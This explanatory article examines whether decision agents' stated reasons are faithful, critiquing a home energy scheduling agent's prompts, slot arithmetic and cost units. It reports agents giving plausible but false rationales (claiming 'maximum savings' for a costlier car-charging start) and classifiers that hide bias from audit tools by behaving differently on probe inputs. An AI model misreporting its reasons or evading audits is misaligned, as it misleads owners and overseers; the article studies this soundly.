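# What automated scheduling and decision agents should tell users, and whether their stated reasons are faithful

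## What a decision agent explains, and what makes a stated reason faithful

A decision agent is software that chooses and carries out an action for someone, such as booking a time slot, without a person approving each step. Such agents now decide when a car charges, who works a shift and whether an applicant gets a loan. Many of them also give a rationale, which is a short reason in words. Researchers study what a rationale should contain so that a person can understand, check or change the decision. They also study whether the stated reason is the one that determined the decision.

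Suppose someone loads a dishwasher at nine in the evening and wants clean plates by seven, and an agent sets it to start at 02:45. Electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour in the evening and 10 cents between midnight and 05:00. One wash takes two hours and uses one kilowatt-hour. From midnight until 02:45, an electric car draws nearly all the power the house's connection allows. The owner may want to know what will happen, when, at what cost, why not at another time, and whether the plan can change. The dishwasher will run one wash from 02:45 to 04:45, for 10 cents instead of 30. It cannot start at midnight, when power is just as cheap, because the car is charging. If the owner wants the wash done sooner, they can make the car wait or run the dishwasher in the evening for 20 cents more.

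Scheduling programs rarely work in clock times, though. A program that divides the day into 96 quarter-hour slots identifies 02:45 by its slot number, which is 11 if the count starts at zero and 12 if it starts at one. This ambiguity is a good reason for an explanation template to include the clock time as well as the slot number.

Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, sort explanations by the question they answer. "What" and "why" questions ask what led to the outcome. "Why not" and "what if" questions call for a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen option with a named alternative, such as a midnight start. "How" questions, such as the owner's "can I change it?", ask what would have to change to get a better outcome. Among systems that reason with explicit rules and constraints, they found that few explanations yet answered "how" questions.

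### Three designs

The basis of a decision is the inputs, rules and computations that produced it. Whether an explanation of the decision can be right depends on whether the explainer has access to that basis. Where the basis is found and who writes the explanation depend on the agent's design.

Some systems use an optimiser, a program that finds the best schedule under an explicit objective and constraints, often by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. For the dishwasher, it picks the start that minimises the sum of p(t) × e(t) over the eight quarter-hours of the wash, where p(t) is the price and e(t) the energy used in quarter-hour t. The wash must end by 07:00, and the dishwasher and car together must stay under the connection's limit. If several starts are equally cheap, the program might take the earliest.

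All of this is on record, so anyone with the program can test a reason by removing one constraint and solving again. Removing the power limit moves the start to midnight, while removing the 07:00 deadline changes nothing. The power limit is therefore binding, meaning it rules out an option the agent would otherwise have chosen, and the deadline is not. A template or a language model then turns the solution into a sentence, which can introduce errors. For example, "so that it finishes before 07:00" would be true of the schedule but would not be the reason for it. Čyras and colleagues warn against calling a system explainable merely because it works with explicit symbols.

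In other systems a language model decides and acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. The model receives the tariff, the car's plan and the owner's request as text. It may write a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. It then issues a command to start the dishwasher in slot 11. This command is the committed action, meaning the one sent for execution. Its basis is the arithmetic that the network performs on the input text, and the log contains no stated objective and no constraint marked as binding. The same model also writes the rationale, by the same process that produces all its other text.

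In loan decisions, a statistical score often decides the outcome. In its simplest form the score is b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is a weight estimated from past cases. The lender refuses anyone below a cutoff. The basis for the decision is the weights, the applicant's data and the cutoff. The lender's staff or software writes the rationale, for example by listing the inputs that lowered the score most. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such regression models self-interpretable because a person can read them directly. For models too complex to read, other software has to build the explanation from outside. The widely used tool LIME queries the model on inputs close to the one in question and fits a simple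 model to the results. This method can be abused. The NIST report describes research in which experimenters built classifiers that hide their bias from such tools by behaving one way on real cases and another way on the slightly altered cases the tools send.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A decision agent's rationale is therefore plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and faithful if it correctly reports the basis of the decision. The same sentence can be equally plausible to a reader on two nights but faithful on only one of them, because faithfulness depends on what happened inside the agent.

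Suppose a language model decides when to run the dishwasher, using a list of available times and their prices. On Monday it compares the prices and picks 02:45 because it has the lowest price. On Tuesday it picks 02:45 again, but only because it is the first time in the list.

| What settled the choice | "Electricity is cheapest then." | "That time came first in the list." |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the price | plausible and faithful | neither plausible nor faithful |
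| Tuesday: the place in the list | plausible, not faithful | faithful, not plausible |

The owner would accept the sentence about price on both nights and could not tell the nights apart by reading it. The sentence about the list sounds like it describes a fault, and on Tuesday it does, which the owner would want to know. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations carry legal consequences.

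There is some reason to expect language models to end up in that cell. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training on human ratings may work against faithful self-explanation. A rater sees the text and not the computation, so a convincing reason earns the same reward whether or not it is the real one. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) scored answers to mainly mathematical and logical questions on twelve attributes and tested which scores best predicted the answer people preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were the best predictors, while faithfulness reached the top five in only one of eight rankings. That low rank means less than it seems to, because the scores came from other language models and the paper's three lead authors, who judged from the text.

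### Four checks on one sentence

People often use "faithful" for other merits of an explanation. Take the rationale "I chose 02:45 because electricity is cheapest then". It can pass or fail each of these checks separately:

- Is it true of the world? The tariff settles that. If the supplier changed its prices this afternoon and the agent still had the old ones, the sentence is false, even though it describes exactly how the agent chose.
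- Do the data shown to the agent support it? An out-of-date price list can support a sentence that the real tariff contradicts.
- Does it match the committed action? If the agent counts slots from one and the dishwasher's software counts from zero, the command for slot 12 starts the machine at 03:00, and the rationale describes a plan that nothing is carrying out.
- Does it name what caused the decision? On Tuesday the sentence was true, the data supported it and the command matched, and the agent had still gone by the order of the list.

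Only the check on the cause fully tests faithfulness. A person with the tariff and the agent's log can do the other checks in minutes, and software can do part of that work. For example, a validator is a deterministic program that checks a committed action against the stated constraints before the action takes effect. It would block a start time that missed the 07:00 deadline, but it cannot determine why the agent picked 02:45.

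The research literature also blurs these distinctions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that defines faithfulness as agreement with the user's input, which is different from an accurate account of the model's own reasoning. It also cites work that counts reasoning as faithful whenever the reasoning and the answer are both correct or both incorrect. Even the definition that Li and colleagues use combines two questions, since either "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence" can support the rationale.

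### The official requirement

The NIST report contains an official statement of the requirement, under the name "explanation accuracy". It is one of four principles for systems that people intend to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, of whatever quality.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands them.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or the system's process.
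- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A dishwasher agent with no prices for tonight would have to report the gap.

Phillips and colleagues note that a system can satisfy their "explanation" and "meaningful" principles with reasons that are wrong. They also separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. A system may choose the best possible start time, such as 02:45, and give a false reason for it, or make a bad choice and describe exactly how it reached it. They don't require an explanation to include every detail. They consider it appropriate for a tornado warning to leave out why the forecasters issued it, because people have to act fast.

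The report could not offer a settled way to measure explanation accuracy in 2021, and researchers still lack one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, and their conclusions can vary by task and model.

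### Reasons that come after the choice

A post hoc rationale is one that the agent, or someone else, composes after the decision is made. It can still be faithful if, for example, a template produces it from an optimiser's record, because the record contains the basis for the decision. A language model keeps no such record. It generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far, so a reason written after the tool call cannot have influenced the call. By then the transcript already contains the 02:45 start, and the model will tend to write a reason that fits it.

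Having a model write its reason before its choice does not ensure that the reason is faithful, since the choice may already be fixed before the model writes anything. Wang and colleagues describe tests by Lanham and colleagues, who cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes in them and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that text. On Lanham and colleagues' measure, reliance on the trace ranged from under 10% for some tasks to over 60% for others.

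An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows roughly how closely later answers follow the transcript. The experimenters told a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options and afterwards asked for its choice. It had no choice to report, and its answers spread across the ten. When a line in the transcript fixed the secret choice as number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the experimenters let the model pick an option and left the pick in the transcript, later answers followed it about 99% of the time. This does not prove that models cannot hold a hidden choice. But an agent asked "why 02:45?" the next morning is in a similar position. The log contains the choice, but unless it also contains the reason, the model has to compose one.

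The model is also biased toward its own earlier answers when it reads its log. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that could see their own earlier answer tended to stick with it. This tendency disappeared when the experimenters attributed the answer to another model. Models then switched answers in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference.

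People can also misreport the reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from a general theory of what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, so their reports are correct when the real cause is also an obvious one.

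Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which weakens their evidence, though they added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports. Critics later objected that the claim about introspection could not be tested as it stood. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) review that dispute in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* and attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed example of a genuine report to compare with a confabulated one.

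*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographed faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once and at most 26% in all, an effect the researchers named choice blindness. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The 2006 study compared 163 reports on swapped faces with 228 ordinary ones, using word counts and statistical analysis of meaning, and again found very few differences. Phillips and colleagues cite choice blindness research in concluding that people do not reliably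 meet the standard of explanation accuracy either.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on people and models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written responses, and 91% of 200 swaps went unnoticed. Wu then calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models had their earlier reasoning in context. When the context held only a bare label of the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every error. Some models, then, had caught the error mostly by rereading what they had written. All fifteen date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

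### How much credit a good rationale earns

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers give persuasive rationales too much credit. The paper is about language models that account for human decisions, such as why a person preferred one gamble to another. Wang credits a model with prediction if it accurately forecasts what people choose, and with generating rationales if its accounts are coherent and plausible. Crediting it with explaining a decision requires evidence that its account tracks what produced the decision, and accurate forecasts and plausible accounts are not enough to show this, even together. A system could meet the first two standards by predicting the choice and then attaching textbook vocabulary to it.

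To earn the stronger credit, researchers would have to state what the account is supposed to track, show that a mere rationaliser would fail the same test, use evidence suited to what is being tracked, and limit the claim to the setting they tested. For example, if the account is that a person took a gamble out of loss aversion, researchers could change the reference point from which the person counts gains and losses and check whether the choice shifts as loss aversion predicts.

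One objection is that an explanation is whatever helps a user understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts this for explanations aimed at users but considers the scientific claim stronger. The two are hard to separate for a decision agent, because an owner who acts on a false reason will change the wrong thing. Wang answers the further objection that people rationalise too by noting that psychologists, for that reason, treat verbal reports as data that need checking.

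The argument also applies to agents that explain their own choices, and in one respect their explanations are easier to check. Wang points out that an account can be faithful to the model's computation and still miss what went on in the human. A decision agent's computation is what produced the decision, so the explanation only has to be faithful to that computation. Experimenters can also rerun it at will, as they do when they plant a cue in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. For the dishwasher, they would rerun the decision with the free times in a different order, and again with the cheap hours moved. If the agent still picks 02:45 when the order changes but picks another time when the prices change, its explanation about price deserves some credit. If it keeps picking the first time listed, the explanation was a rationalisation.

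## A home energy agent told to report slot numbers, clock times, prices and a reason

*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes an agent that schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger using Austrian electricity prices. Its prompts include a passage headed "Decision Transparency", which requires the agent to report a slot number with its clock time, a duration, a sum of prices and a brief reason for each choice. The authors published the prompts in full, so anyone can compare the reasons the agent has to give with the steps it has to follow. A journal version with the same title and main results appeared in 2026.

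### From a request to a schedule

The system consists of four agents that run on the same language model. An orchestrator deals with the owner's request, and three specialists each handle one appliance. The orchestrator follows a pattern called ReAct, in which a model writes a thought, issues one command, reads the result and starts again. A request to schedule everything for tomorrow goes through these steps:

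1. The orchestrator fetches tomorrow's wholesale electricity prices from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. There are 96 prices, one for each quarter-hour from 00:00 to 23:45.
2. Because the request includes the car, the orchestrator also reads the owner's Google Calendar and works out when the car must be ready.
3. It passes the prices and any constraints to a specialist. The specialist calls a calculator, which adds up the prices in every possible run of consecutive slots and marks the run with the lowest sum. A two-hour wash takes eight slots, so the calculator compares 89 possible starts.
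4. The specialist writes a recommendation in a fixed format, and the orchestrator picks out the start slot and the duration.
5. The orchestrator issues a schedule command, which is the committed action. Software turns it into a list of 96 ones and zeros that a device controller can follow.
6. Once it has scheduled every appliance, the orchestrator writes a summary for the owner.

This design falls between an optimiser and an agent that leaves everything to a language model, because only the calculator's sums are exact and recorded.

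### What the 75 runs tested

El Makroum and colleagues ran the system 75 times using the openly available models Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared each schedule with one from a separate optimiser. They describe the optimiser as mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), although it tries every permitted start and keeps the cheapest.

When the request covered only the washing machine, all three models found the best start time in all 15 runs. Another 15 runs covered all three appliances. Llama scheduled all of them optimally in all five of its runs. Qwen scheduled all three in only one run, and gave the car a start time the optimiser had not chosen. GPT-OSS never scheduled all three, and in four runs it stopped after scheduling the washing machine, even though the prompt contained a warning not to skip any appliance.

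In the other 45 runs, the experimenters asked which three hours of the day were the most expensive. The right answer was 06:30 to 09:30. With no guidance, no model used the calculator and none answered correctly. The experimenters then added one line recommending the calculator. Llama used it in all five runs but still answered incorrectly each time. It succeeded only after they added that expensive periods have the highest sum and cheap periods the lowest. This was the closest the study came to testing what the agent tells its owner, and it shows that a model can have the right numbers and still give the wrong answer.

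These results come from one household on one day, 14 October 2025. The experimenters set the models to pick the most probable next word every time, so five runs on the same prices are closer to one test than to five independent ones. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) later tested five models on a similar task over a longer period.

El Makroum and colleagues measured whether the schedules were optimal, but not whether the stated reasons were faithful or whether an owner could understand them. Their slides about the system, *Large Language Models as Decision-Making Agents in Energy Systems*, list explaining decisions in plain language as an advantage over a traditional optimiser and "No real-world user evaluation" as a limitation.

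### Who reads each field

The template for the washing machine has four lines, with some information meant for the program and some for a person. The first line gives the recommended start as a slot number and a clock time, for example "Slot 14 (03:30)". The second gives the duration in slots and minutes, the third gives the sum of the prices in euros per megawatt-hour, and the fourth gives the reasoning.

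| Field | Use to the program | Use to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Start slot | Goes into the schedule command | None without a conversion |
| Clock time | None | Shows when the machine starts |
| Duration in slots | Goes into the schedule command | None without a conversion |
| Duration in minutes | None | Shows how long the machine runs |
| Sum of prices | Can go into the summary as a cost | Ranks start times for one appliance |
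| Reasoning | Can go into the command's "reasoning" entry | Helps the owner judge the choice |

The schedule command contains only the slot number, so the clock time that the specialist writes beside it doesn't affect when the machine starts. If the specialist wrote "Slot 14 (04:30)", the machine would still start at 03:30, and the owner would have the wrong time. The scheduling software converts slots to clock times itself, and showing the owner the software's time would be safer.

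The prompt gives the purpose of the fixed format as "reliable parsing by the orchestrator system", although the heading "Decision Transparency" suggests that the report is for the owner. The owner reads the orchestrator's final summary, which, according to the paper, covers the scheduled appliances, the total and individual costs, and confirmation that the schedules went through. That list doesn't include reasons, and the orchestrator's prompt has no required format for the summary, so a specialist could give a good reason that never reaches the owner. A dashboard shows the orchestrator's thoughts and commands for each run, but few people would look through a log to find out why the dishwasher starts at 2:45.

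### From slot numbers to clock times

A slot's clock time is its number multiplied by 15 minutes, counted from midnight. Slot 14 is 210 minutes after midnight, or 03:30. This works only if slot numbers start at zero, the price list starts at midnight and the day has 24 hours.

The paper's optimiser numbers its slots from 0 to 95, but it is less clear what time slot 0 starts. According to the paper, the price tool returns prices from 00:00 to 23:45, while the orchestrator's prompt describes it as fetching prices for "the next 24 hours". If a list began at 21:00, slot 14 would start at 00:30.

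The 24-hour day fails twice a year. Austria moves its clocks forward from 02:00 to 03:00 on the last Sunday in March, and back from 03:00 to 02:00 on the last Sunday in October. If the slots count quarter-hours that have actually passed since midnight, the same slot number then means a different time:

| Day | Quarter-hours in the day | Slot 14 begins | Slot 28 begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 96 | 03:30 | 07:00 |
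| Clocks go forward (March) | 92 | 04:30 | 08:00 |
| Clocks go back (October) | 100 | 02:30 | 06:00 |

The car agent uses slot 28 for its default deadline of 07:00. On the March Sunday, a car that finishes charging by slot 28 could be an hour late for someone who needs it at seven. On the October Sunday, 02:30 happens twice and slot 14 is the second one, so an owner given only "02:30" can't tell which is meant.

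Suppose the appliance starts instead when the clock shows 03:30. The owner has the right time, but the machine runs an hour earlier or later than the period whose prices the agent compared. The paper describes only 96-slot days, and its lists of prices and of ones and zeros both have 96 entries. An agent could avoid most of this confusion by storing each start as a date and time with its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and converting it to local time for the owner. The template has no date either, so "03:30" could mean tonight or tomorrow night.

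Finish times are also a problem. The washing machine's final format leaves them out, so the owner has to add the duration to the start time. The dishwasher's format includes an "End timeslot", but this could mean either the last slot the machine occupies or the slot that begins when it finishes. A dishwasher that starts in slot 11 and runs for six slots last occupies slot 16, which begins at 04:00, and finishes at 04:15, when slot 17 begins. An owner who read "Slot 16 (04:00)" would expect clean dishes 15 minutes early.

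The paper itself contains errors of this kind. Its optimal schedule for 15 October has these times:

| Appliance | Stated start | Duration | Finish by addition | Finish stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charger | 00:15 | 6 hours | 06:15 | 06:15 |
| Washing machine | 02:30 | 2 hours | 04:30 | 06:30 |
| Dishwasher | 02:45 | 90 minutes | 04:15 | 06:15 |

The car's times fit, but the finish times for the other two appliances are both exactly two hours too late. Austria is two hours ahead of UTC in October, so someone may have mixed up time zones, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Three people who know the system well missed the mistake. A program that computed each finish time from the start time and duration would not have made this mistake.

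### From a price sum to a cost

The template asks for the "Sum of prices", which is easy to mistake for the cost of running the machine. Suppose electricity costs 80 euros per megawatt-hour all night, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The eight prices for a wash add up to 640. The wash doesn't cost 640 of anything. To get the cost in euros, multiply the sum by the machine's power in kilowatts and by a quarter of an hour, and divide by 1,000 to convert megawatt-hours to kilowatt-hours:

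cost = sum of prices × power × 0.25 ÷ 1,000

For the 2-kilowatt washing machine, this is 640 × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.32 euros. At the same flat price, and if each appliance draws its rated power throughout, the three compare as follows:

| Appliance | Power | Slots | Sum of prices | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 2.0 kW | 8 | 640 | 4.0 kWh | €0.32 |
| Dishwasher | 1.8 kW | 6 | 480 | 2.7 kWh | €0.22 |
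| Car charger | 7.4 kW | 24 | 1,920 | 44.4 kWh | €3.55 |

The price sum is enough to find the cheapest start for one appliance, because the power and duration are the same for every start. It can't be used to compare costs between appliances, because it leaves out their power. The car's sum is three times the washing machine's, but charging the car costs 11 times as much. Adding the three appliances' sums therefore wouldn't give a useful household total. The orchestrator has to report a total estimated cost and has the power ratings to calculate it, but none of the printed prompts contains the formula.

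The optimiser also adds up prices without multiplying them by power. This causes no problem in the paper, because the optimiser schedules each appliance separately. It would matter if the appliances had to share a limit, such as the one on a house's connection. Moving the car to a more expensive quarter-hour costs about four times as much as moving the dishwasher to the same one, but the two moves are equal in the paper's formula.

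The units also appear not to match. The template and the optimiser use euros per megawatt-hour, but according to the paper's description of the price tool, prices arrive in euros per kilowatt-hour, the unit also used in the slides' price chart. If the description is right, the calculator returns 0.64 for the wash instead of 640, and the agent reports it as "0.64 EUR/MWh". An owner might reasonably read that as 64 cents, which is twice the real cost. The same misreading would understate the cost of charging the car, because the sum is 1.92 and the charge costs 3.55 euros.

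Even a correct conversion gives only part of the bill. El Makroum and colleagues note that wholesale prices differ from what households typically pay. An explanation that includes a cost in euros should name the tariff used to calculate it, or the owner will compare that cost with the electricity bill and conclude the agent is wrong.

### Checking the reason against the rule

The last field is the reasoning. The prompts prescribe most of the decision, which is unusual for a language model. The washing machine and dishwasher agents must call the calculator once and report the start with the lowest sum, which the calculator labels min_window_index. Their instructions include the line "The min_window_index field IS your answer". If the model follows these instructions, "this window has the lowest total price" is a faithful reason. It is also easy to check, since the log contains every sum.

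The agent's instructions can conflict when the owner sets a deadline. The washing machine's prompt requires the agent to respect limits such as having the laundry done by eight in the morning. But the calculator receives only the prices and the number of slots, so the cheapest start it finds may be too late, and the prompt has no step for choosing another. The agent would then have to either miss the deadline or ignore the calculator's result, and the owner could tell which only from the reason it gives.

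The car agent does have such a step. By default the car must be ready by 07:00, which is slot 28, and charging takes 24 slots. The agent first looks at the cheapest start of the whole day and uses it if it meets the deadline. If not, the agent must take the *latest* start that does. With these numbers, the latest start is slot 4, or 01:00, whatever the prices are. The paper's optimiser instead takes the *cheapest* start that meets the deadline.

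An example shows the difference. Suppose solar power makes electricity cheapest in the middle of the day, so the cheapest start overall is 11:00. That misses the deadline. Only five starts meet it, and the price sums below are invented:

| Start | Finish | Sum of 24 prices (EUR/MWh) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 0 (00:00) | 06:00 | 2,010 | €3.72 |
| Slot 1 (00:15) | 06:15 | 1,980 | €3.66 |
| Slot 2 (00:30) | 06:30 | 1,995 | €3.69 |
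| Slot 3 (00:45) | 06:45 | 2,030 | €3.76 |
| Slot 4 (01:00) | 07:00 | 2,080 | €3.85 |

The optimiser would start at 00:15. The agent, if it follows its instructions, starts at 01:00, the most expensive of the five options. It must then explain "why this window is optimal", and the prompt's sample answer is "This window captures the overnight off-peak period for maximum savings". The 01:00 window is overnight, but it saves the least. A faithful reason would be that the cheapest hours miss the 07:00 deadline, and in such cases the agent's rule is to start as late as possible.

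The false reason matters more than the 19-cent loss, because it hides what the owner could change. The owner has no reason to look further after reading about maximum savings. If the agent had said instead that the deadline ruled out the cheapest hours, the owner might have remembered that they were working from home the next day and let the car charge at midday.

The wording of the request makes such errors more likely. Asking why a window is optimal assumes that it is and invites an argument in its favour. The agent could answer "I took the latest start that met the deadline" if it were asked how it chose the window. The orchestrator's prompt has a similar problem, because its sample schedule command gives the reason "Optimal cost window" before anyone has looked at a price. El Makroum and colleagues describe their system as working without example demonstrations. This is fair for worked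 schedules, but the model does receive sample reasons, and they did not measure how often it reused them. If it copied one every night, the reason would be right on many nights, and an owner would have no way to tell when it was wrong.

One sample breaks the rule it illustrates. The car agent's prompt gives "Slot 5 (01:15)" as an example of a recommended start, but a six-hour charge from 01:15 ends at 07:15, which is 15 minutes after the default deadline.

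The 75 runs could not have exposed the false reason. On the day of the test, the cheapest charging period also met the deadline, so the agent never needed its fallback rule. El Makroum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conflicts between cost and deadlines, and recommend doing so. With little extra work, the experimenters could check the reasons in the same experiment by moving the cheapest hours to midday, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the agent still wrote about savings.

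### Constraints the owner never sees

An owner would also want to know where the 07:00 deadline came from. It is the default in the car agent's prompt, but the optimiser's formula requires charging to end 30 minutes before the next calendar event. The test calendar had office hours from 08:00, so the formula gives a deadline of 07:30 and a latest start of 01:30. The paper's list of settings instead has a latest start of 01:00, to finish by 07:00. If the explanation said "07:00, the default setting" rather than "your deadline", the owner would know that the agent had not used the calendar and would know what to change.

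Another limit is that the program plans a single calendar day, starting at midnight. A car plugged in at 18:00 could charge from 23:00 to 05:00, but the program can't represent that schedule because it crosses midnight. If the owner asks "why not 23:00?", the faithful answer is that the agent never considered that schedule, whatever the prices were.

A limit can also be missing from the program. El Makroum and colleagues split the problem into three separate ones, which is valid only if the appliances share no limit. They justify the split by saying that the appliances do not run at the same time, but in their own optimal schedule the car, the washing machine and the dishwasher are all on from 02:45 to 04:15, drawing a total of 11.2 kilowatts. Even a well-explained schedule won't work if the house's connection can't supply that much.

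### Two standards for comparison

IEEE, an engineering association that also writes technical standards, published a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems called IEEE 7001-2021. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that they helped to write. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for each group of people with an interest in the system. For users of robots, the levels are:

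- Level 0: no transparency.
- Level 1: a manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances.
- Level 2: an interactive visualisation or simulation in place of the manual.
- Level 3: a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
- Level 4: a function that answers "what would you do if … ?"
- Level 5: not defined.

The energy agent's reasoning field comes closest to level 3, although the agent writes its reason without being asked, and the reason may not reach the owner. Level 4 would let the owner ask what would happen if the car had to be ready by six. The orchestrator could find out by consulting the car specialist and then stopping, but its instructions require a schedule command after each recommendation, so an owner who was only curious might end up with a new schedule.

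Winfield and colleagues think some systems don't need levels 3 and 4, such as an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner that does only a few things and can signal them with lights and sounds. An energy agent also does only a few things, but its reasons can change every night with the prices, so lights and a manual would not be enough.

The draft defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. The sentence about maximum savings doesn't meet that definition. But the test for each level is whether the required function is present, so an assessor who checked only for a "why" function could pass an agent that answered every question with the same false sentence. Winfield and colleagues' working group debated a related problem, whether a system should interpret its own log for people at all, because the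 interpretation could introduce errors.

The levels for users also don't require the agent to explain why it chose one time over another, such as 01:00 rather than 00:15. A level 3 answer has to explain what the agent did, and a level 4 answer has to explain what it would do in other circumstances. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) makes a similar criticism of an example assessment of a medical diagnosis system in the IEEE standard. The assessment covers "why" and "what if" questions, but not contrastive questions ("why this rather than that"), the system's confidence, or what a person would have to change to get a different recommendation.

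The ISO/IEC technical specification TS 6254 (2025) distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, from a justification, which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part in it. Either can count as an explanation once someone has put it in a form that people understand. This sense of "rationale" is narrower than the usual one. By these definitions, a user who asks why a window is optimal is asking for a justification. On the night in the example, nobody could honestly justify the 01:00 start on price, because a cheaper start was available.

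TS 6254 also defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. We can test an explanation by treating the agent's reason as a rule and comparing the schedule it produces with the one the agent chose. "Maximum savings before 07:00" leads to a start at 00:15, but the agent chose 01:00, so the explanation fails. "The latest start that meets the deadline" leads to 01:00 and passes. Passing doesn't prove that the model followed that rule internally, but failing shows that the stated reason doesn't fully account for the agent's choice.

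ISO/IEC allow explanations for end users to put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to a system's inner workings. That is sensible if it means leaving out the 96 prices and the calculator, but it can't justify a false reason, because the aim is to emphasise what the user can control. In the car example, the user can control the deadline, but the template has no field for it.

### What the template leaves out

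The deadline is one of several things an owner would need. These are the main gaps, with what each field would contain for the car in the example:

- **The binding constraint.** The car must be ready by 07:00, a default setting, and this rules out the cheaper hours from 11:00 to 17:00.
- **The runner-up.** A start at 00:15 also meets the deadline and costs 3.66 euros.
- **The data source.** The prices are Austrian wholesale prices from ENTSO-E, with the date they apply to and the time the agent fetched them.
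- **The time zone and date.** "01:00 on 16 October, Austrian summer time" has only one meaning.
- **The cost in money.** Charging costs 3.85 euros at those prices, before any other charges on the bill.

The template also has no place to report what the agent failed to do. In four of its runs, GPT-OSS was asked to schedule all three appliances but left the dishwasher and the car unscheduled. An owner could read a correct and complete explanation of the washing machine's schedule and still find the car uncharged in the morning.

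Ordinary software can fill in all of these fields without a language model. It can work out the times and costs, list the starts that meet the deadline, and compare the appliances in the request with those in the schedule. It can also determine whether the day's cheapest start met the deadline, which decides whether the reason should be about price. A language model could then turn these facts into a readable sentence, and a program could check the numbers in it.

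For the car, the result might read: "Your car will charge from 01:00 to 07:00 on 16 October, for about €3.85. The cheapest hours would miss your 07:00 deadline. Starting at 00:15 would also meet the deadline and cost €3.66." A user who read this would probably ask why the car wasn't starting at 00:15, and so find the fault in the agent's rule.

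## Household schedules that contradict the agent's own explanation

A language model can describe a deadline correctly and then send a command that misses it. Jonah and colleagues found this in July 2026 when they tested a home energy agent with the same three appliances as the Austrian one. Their tests included situations that the 2025 experiments left out, such as deadlines that rule out the cheapest hours, a limit on the household's power, and requests that no schedule can satisfy.

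The agent is a single language model with six tools, which fetch prices, fetch a weather forecast, estimate solar output, find the cheapest window for an appliance, schedule an appliance, and report that no schedule is possible. The day has 48 half-hour slots. Prices come from Octopus Agile, a British tariff whose rates change every half-hour and sometimes drop below zero. The experimenters ran the agent more than 1,100 times across five language models and used a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimiser as the reference. They counted a schedule only if the agent committed it through the scheduling tool, regardless of what it told the owner.

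### Structured commands and commands in prose

On 12 tariff days between 20 April and 20 June 2026, the agent had to schedule either one appliance or all three. The experimenters also varied how the model issued its commands. With native function calling, the model outputs structured data that names a tool and gives a value for each of its inputs, such as "dishwasher" and "slot 5". With text-parsed commands, the model writes free text and other software has to find the command in it. If the software doesn't recognise a command, nothing happens.

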